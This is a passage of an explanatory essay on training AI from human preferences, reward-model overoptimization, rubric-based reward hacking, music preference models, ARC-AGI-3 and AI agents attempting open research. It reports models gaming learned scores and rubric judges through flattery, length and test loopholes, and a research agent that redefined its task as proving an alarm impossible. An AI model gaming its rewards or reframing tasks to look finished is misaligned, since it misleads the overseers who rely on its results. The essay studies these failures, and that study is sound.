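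This removes one of the obstacles to using a person as the test in a universal search. The network scores the million candidate tunes, so she has to judge only perhaps a few hundred pairs. The score also measures partial success, which McCarthy's methods could not do. But the predictions of which tune she will prefer depend only on the differences between scores, and adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged. The scores therefore rank the tunes without showing whether any of them is good.

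### The backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The three steps ran at the same time, so the clips showed better attempts as the robot improved. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* presents the backflip as a task that is simple to judge but hard to specify.

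Some success criteria are hard but not impossible to specify by hand. According to *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), Christiano and colleagues also wrote a reward for backflips that increased with the number of flips in a given time. They gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, so they knew what the system needed. In other experiments, they hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and gave them only a sentence or two describing each task. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the system needed about 700 comparisons to nearly match one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

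People could also say they couldn't compare two clips, and the program then discarded the pair. Discarding such pairs is sensible for backflips, where the clips were probably just unclear, but it would be less sensible for someone torn between justice and mercy, because the fitted score would still rank every pair, including the ones she refused to rank.

The kind of score also matters. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes using 300 comparisons to train the same robot to do a double backflip. A score that took the robot's history into account worked, but one that depended only on the current moment failed, because the robot looks much the same in its first rotation as in its second. The robot waiter needed a memory for the same reason.

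### Pushing a learned score too far

A learned score is a proxy for what people want, and a system trained to raise it will also exploit its errors. Measuring the damage would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large scoring model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth, used it to compare pairs of answers from a language model, and trained smaller scoring models on those comparisons. Then they pushed the language model towards answers that the smaller models scored highly, and checked how the large model scored those answers.

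They optimized for the proxy score using either reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, or best-of-*n*, which has the unchanged model write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

Gao and colleagues measured the pushing by a distance *d*, which grows as the chosen answers become less typical of the original model. (It is the square root of a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) For best-of-*n*, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true score, starting from zero, followed these curves:

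- Best-of-*n*: *d* × (α − β × *d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d* × (α − β × log *d*)

The constant α reflects the gains from optimizing against the proxy, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains. Best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and loses all its gains at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gains at about 2.7 times that distance.

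With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True score of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | 0.86 |

On these figures, keeping the best of ten million answers is worse than keeping the best of ten. The last row is an extrapolation, but Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers and then found that it predicted a run with 60,000.

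Results for single questions are less regular than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, the usual answer, with a true score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was a swirling cloud of debris from a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a true score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a true score of 0.55. The stand-in for people, which gave the true scores, rated the pothole above the sponge, so it apparently wasn't a perfect judge of riddles either.

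Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores. If half the variation in proxy scores is error, and the error and the true quality both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. Such error makes the gains smaller than they look but can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may reward length, and the system will then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

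More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2*pM*)),

where σ is the spread in true quality, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The reason is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about the rest. Even somebody who ranked those answers perfectly could only pick the best of them, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

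They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large scoring model in place of people. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gains, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log *M* without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%, and doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. The practical advice is therefore to limit how strongly you optimise against the proxy according to how many judgements you have.

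### Checkable answers and written rubrics

Language models have improved a great deal at mathematics and programming through training on answers that a program can check. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. No such check exists for medical advice or an essay. One common substitute is a rubric written for each question, which lists criteria such as "names the most common side effect" and "tells the patient when to see a doctor". Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not. An answer that meets criteria worth 6 points out of 10 gets a reward of 0.6.

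Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger, more expensive judge marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, but the proxy in *Rubric Dropout* is a human-readable checklist.

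Ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step could reduce the decline, since no single trick would raise the score every time. With about half the criteria dropped, the average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. But the science score still fell by 16 points from its peak, and dropping criteria barely raised the peaks. In the smallest model, dropping half the criteria didn't help with medicine.

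A better judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak judge and a strong one, and used a panel of three leading AI models to check the marking. During medical training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% later. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Many of the wrong marks went to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required symptoms.

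Even accurate marking did not make the medical answers better overall. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel compared them without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
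|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. People can fairly easily list what a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way in which an answer might be bloated or misleading. A rubric is meant to turn a recognisable criterion into a stated one, and here the answers got worse on the parts that nobody had stated. The experiment is limited because the panel consisted of AI models, which may share blind spots, and because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once.

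Tasks with checkable answers have loopholes too, but usually of a different kind. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts models that game explicit rules, such as the tests for a program, with models that win over a judge through flattery, self-praise and length. A programmer can fix a faulty test once somebody finds the fault, but it is harder to write a rule that penalises flattery without also penalising politeness.

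### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

If training on mathematics also made models better at essays and advice, the lack of a test for essays would matter less. Huan, Li and colleagues looked for this kind of transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They tested about twenty models that were good at mathematics, and most did not show similar gains elsewhere. When they then trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning produced skills that carried over well to other tasks, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it forget general abilities. But most of the other tasks, such as science questions and coding, also have fairly definite answers.

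The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early 2025 model, by rewarding correct answers. The model became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language and, for general tasks, scores learned from human preferences.

For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu collected 4,729 judgements about which of two pieces of writing was better. Leading language models of the time, including ones that excelled at reasoning, predicted these judgements barely better than chance. A scoring model trained specifically on writing got 74% right. When the researchers used it to choose among several revisions of a draft, experienced writers preferred the chosen version 66% of the time.

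Skill carries over from one checkable subject to another, at least with the right kind of training, but these results give little reason to expect it to carry over to judging prose. Models have improved since early 2025, and some may now judge prose much better. The success of the specialised scoring model suggests that the other models lacked people's judgements about writing, as we would expect if the reply to the critics is right.

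### Music

A music generator can be tuned on listeners' choices in the same way. *MusicRL* (2024), a paper from Google, collected 300,000 comparisons from users of a text-to-music generator and used them to train it further. Listeners preferred the result to the original. The paper also found that sound quality and fit to the user's description explained only part of what people liked, so the comparisons contained information that nobody had specified.

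*TuneJury* (2026) describes a scoring model that predicts which of two clips a listener would choose. Training two generators to raise this score worked for both. The generator that started with low scores also moved closer to a reference collection of music and followed its instructions better, but the one that started with higher scores got worse in both respects. This fits the curves of Gao and colleagues if the second generator was already closer to the peak.

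Listening tests are good at ranking music generators. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025), about 2,500 people made 15,000 comparisons of 6,000 songs by 12 generators. That gives more than a thousand comparisons for each generator but no more than about five for each song. So you could use the results to choose a generator but not to find the best song.

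A vote also doesn't show why the listener preferred a clip. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) analyses votes from Music Arena, where people compare two pieces generated from the same request and say which they like better. Their votes depended far more on how musical a piece sounded than on whether it matched the request. A score based on such votes may therefore be high for a lovely ballad even when the request was for bebop. The person who made the request might be happy with the ballad, but a composer working on commission couldn't assume that the client would be.

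Jazz is a harder test because a solo develops over several minutes. Shih-Lun Wu and Yi-Hsuan Yang trained a program, the Jazz Transformer, on transcriptions of real solos. In a listening test they reported in 2020, listeners rated its pieces clearly lower than real ones. When Wu and Yang analysed the pieces, they found, among other faults, that they lacked the repeated structures of real jazz. Generators have improved greatly since then, but such repetition is still hard to judge from a short clip.

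In the same year, Hakimi, Bhonker and El-Yaniv published *BebopNet*, which comes closest to a machine that learns one person's taste in jazz. They trained a network on solos by famous bebop players so that it could improvise over any chord sequence. They then had individual listeners rate its solos, fitted a separate scoring function to each listener's ratings, and used it to choose between possible continuations as the network improvised. They concluded that a program can model and raise a particular listener's enjoyment. However, the network had already learned to play bebop by imitating Parker and others, so the listeners' ratings only had to guide its choices.

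A preference score covers only part of what composers do. Rohrmeier distinguishes creativity within a problem setting from creativity that changes the setting, such as deciding to write a musical joke or a piece made of quotations. A listener comparing a musical joke with an ordinary tune may miss the joke and choose the tune, and her choice then counts against the whole idea of writing one. A score fitted to the choices of swing fans in 1939 would probably have been low for much of the bebop that Parker was playing a few years later. Some of those fans changed their minds after hearing more bebop, but the score would have stayed the same until it was refitted to new judgements.

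### Disagreement and changes of mind

The method works best for criteria that people can recognise, but it can also uncover a hidden criterion if the person who knows it chooses honestly. In both cases the person still helps define the problem, though this can take as little as an hour of watching clips.

When people disagree, fitting one score to everybody's choices amounts to averaging their preferences. Suppose 60% of a café's customers prefer bossa nova and 40% prefer bebop. The fitted score puts bossa nova ahead by about 0.4, and a system that simply maximises the score will play only bossa nova. Averaging can also erase preferences. Fitting a score to the choices of the three flatmates whose majority votes on cleaning rotas formed a cycle would give all three rotas the same score, as if nobody cared which one they used.

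Separate scores, like those for the jazz listeners, avoid this when each person can have her own tune. But the flatmates have to share a rota, so somebody must decide whose choices count and how much. A company that hires people to compare answers faces the same decision. Music teachers agree with each other about children's compositions far more than professional composers do, so hiring teachers rather than composers as judges could change what a system learns to write.

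An open criterion requires people to keep judging. Christiano and colleagues found they needed fresh comparisons even for fixed goals, because a system in training soon does things that nobody has judged. When they collected judgements only at the start, one system learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into *k* rounds, with new judgements before each, should add β × *d* × log *k* to the true score, though they assume the constants stay the same from round to round.

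The program also has to give old choices less weight when people change their minds. Suppose a gardener compares 300 pairs of plans and picks the sunny garden 80% of the time. Then she spends a hot afternoon outdoors and picks the shady one in 80% of the next 100 pairs. If the program treats all 400 choices equally, 65% of them favour sun, and it will recommend a garden she no longer wants. Giving more weight to recent choices would fix this, but the programmer would have to decide how quickly the weight of old choices should fall. If it falls too fast, a few choices made on one cold morning could switch the recommendation back to the sunny garden.

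## AI systems given hidden goals or open research questions

When a system is trained on people's choices, people tell it which of two attempts is better. Researchers have also tested AI systems on games without telling them the goal, and on research questions with no published answer. These tests are the most direct evidence about step 4 of the critics' argument, the claim that a general method leaves somebody else to define the problem.

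### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. After each action, the player sees how the grid has changed. AI systems are told "Your goal is to win", but not what winning means. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge of other games helps little.

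In a game called FT09, the screen shows an arrangement of coloured tiles. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to discover that the patterned tiles are instructions. Each game has several levels, and later levels keep the same mechanics but add new objects, layouts or constraints (*VISTA*, 2026).

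The first level is deliberately easy, and finishing it shows the player what a win looks like. The criterion for winning is hidden, but the game tests for it, and the player can use that test by trying things until the level ends. Blind search would eventually succeed, but the designers aimed for levels that a random player would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The scoring also penalises blind search. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%. It gets nothing for an unfinished level and a small bonus for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels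 and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can consider any number of possible aims between moves without lowering its score.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from games the foundation keeps private.

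The 62.7% figure is for the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects the model to the task. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a second harness, the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
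|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The games and their aims are the same in both columns, so Astra probably did worse with the Standard harness mainly because it could remember less between turns, rather than because it failed to work out the aims. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after the systems could finish the games.

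The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily finish them all.

The results from March fit Roitblat's claim that people do the structuring. The foundation had hired researchers to write harnesses around three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on another game but stayed at 0% on a third. Astra needed no such harness. In a separate trial, where it could write and run programs, it built its own description of a maze game called tu93. It began with a program for finding a way through the maze, then added rules for combat and later a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Unlike Chapman and Kaelbling's learner, Astra added new terms as it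 needed them.

People seem to approach these games a little differently from AI agents. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which compares people thinking aloud with AI agents, reports that people more often explore without a definite hypothesis, though both groups commonly test hypotheses.

The scores show that AI systems can infer a goal that nobody has stated. However, a company could raise its model's score by training it on thousands of similar games, which would make the score less informative about other kinds of hidden goals. The foundation tries to prevent this by making the private games unlike the public ones.

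The scores also don't measure whether an AI system can decide on a goal when nobody has set one. A designer chose each win condition before anyone played, and ARC Prize itself describes the goals as "closed-ended". Players also know they have met the condition because they advance to a new level, while someone planning a garden gets no such confirmation that her design is right.

### Two unpublished research questions

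Research gives less feedback than a game, and a researcher often has to change the question along the way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The findings weren't online yet, so the agents couldn't look them up.

The first question was whether researchers could break a language model's "persona" (its stable patterns of behaviour) into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

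The second was to design an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Suppose a hospital uses such a model and starts to admit a different mix of patients. The alarm should go off if the predictions get substantially worse, but not if the new data merely look different, and it has to work before anyone knows the right answers. The design also had to use a feature specific to this type of model.

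Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

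The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. The reviewer of the personas paper found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the agent had hand-picked the traits. The alarm agent had tried several signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The alarm the agent proposed used only the model's predictions, so it didn't exploit anything special about the model. It scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

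Most of the problems began after the agents' first ideas failed. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on a method after 5. The alarm agent tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and no new ones after that. Both had an AI reviewer that found many of the same faults as the human authors and never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. When a more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

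The alarm agent did reformulate its problem, from building an alarm to arguing that nobody could build one. The new task was easier to finish but no use to someone who wanted an alarm. The experiment may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness. This time the agent found real data, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

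Two questions can't show that AI systems are incapable of open-ended research in principle, or even that they rarely succeed at it. Before the experiment, twelve of the coauthors estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%. An agent with a 30% chance on each question would fail both about half the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The grading wasn't blind either, since the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent several months answering the same questions in their own way, and no human team tried to answer them in six days. Some of the core team had taken the position that runaway AI self-improvement isn't imminent, which they disclose as a possible source of bias. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, used poor judgement or simply got stuck on their first approach. But recognising the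 papers' worst faults, such as treating a few failed attempts as proof that something is impossible, doesn't depend on taste.

The experiment tested how agents pursue an open question that researchers have chosen for them. The researchers had also decided what a useful answer would look like, including when the alarm should not go off.

### Failures that somebody had already measured

Agents do much better when the target comes with a measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave agents ten known faults of language models to reduce. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (getting round a model's safeguards). Public benchmarks already measured each fault. The agents had to devise training methods and data that improved the scores without much harming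 the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced the faults significantly. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the researchers had held back, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. This suggests that the methods weren't just exploiting flaws in the benchmarks, as systems do when they optimize a learned score too far.

The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison was uneven because the researchers developed one-shot methods, while the agents' result reflects only their strongest ones. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that the agents didn't need human help to choose a method once they had a target.

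The benchmarks may not explain the whole difference between the two studies' results, because the studies also differed in their tasks, their judges and their standards for success. Reducing a fault is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. A cleaner comparison would give the same agents the same question twice, once with a benchmark and once without.

Somebody also had to decide that sycophancy was a fault and write tests for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much AI safety research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where both people and agents could miss a systematic mistake and become confident in a wrong conclusion. The success with ten measured faults doesn't answer this argument, which concerns faults that nobody has a reliable way to measure.

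### Who picks the problems

Companies that build AI systems now use them for much of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's agents do 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The company also claims to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. They had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

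OpenAI made these measurements itself and used an AI agent to classify which tasks had succeeded. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This probably understates how much planning they do, because a plan like "try a smaller model first" takes five words, while the program that carries it out may take thousands. OpenAI has people set the priorities, but that doesn't show that agents would choose badly.

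In mathematics, it is easier to see who asked the question. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the manuscripts answer about one in eleven of the problems posed. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades, including one about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, a problem that OpenAI (2026) traces to Paul Erdős in 1946.

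People also chose which results to release. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts are the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. While working on a proof, the model had to decide for itself which intermediate statements to try to prove. This is real problem-setting, but on a small scale and with a fixed test, since an intermediate statement is useful if it leads to the proof.

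Only some of the proofs have been checked by computer. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. An independent group of mathematicians advised the company on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

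Lean can't check whether a result is new or important. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Outsiders also don't know exactly what OpenAI asked. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that nearly all the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. That leaves people little room to steer the work once it starts, but a prompt can contain a hint about the method. As Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes, the advisory group had urged companies to disclose their prompts, but OpenAI did not publish its own.

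Some evidence suggests that the prompts may not have contributed much. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic that his company's public model reproduced about half of the August results in a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The claim comes from a rival company, and whoever set up the test knew that an AI could solve all ten problems, which helps in choosing what to work on.

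In a few cases, AI systems have come closer to posing the question themselves. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how OpenAI and a group of physicists showed that a quantity in particle physics, long assumed to be zero, is nonzero in a special case. GPT-5.2 proposed the formula for that case, and another OpenAI model proved it. GPT-5.2 did more than a system that is given a finished conjecture, because it proposed the statement to be proved, but the formula described something physicists already studied.

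In another project, Anthropic spent $100,000 having Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes one of the prompts, which included the reminder "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The "again" suggests Claude had been told this before. Claude could choose its own targets, but someone at Anthropic was still telling it which findings were worth having.

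OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, hopes that the system will generate research questions itself. A language model can already write a thousand research questions in an afternoon. To find out whether any are good, researchers would have to work on some of them and see whether the answers turn out to matter, which can take decades in mathematics.
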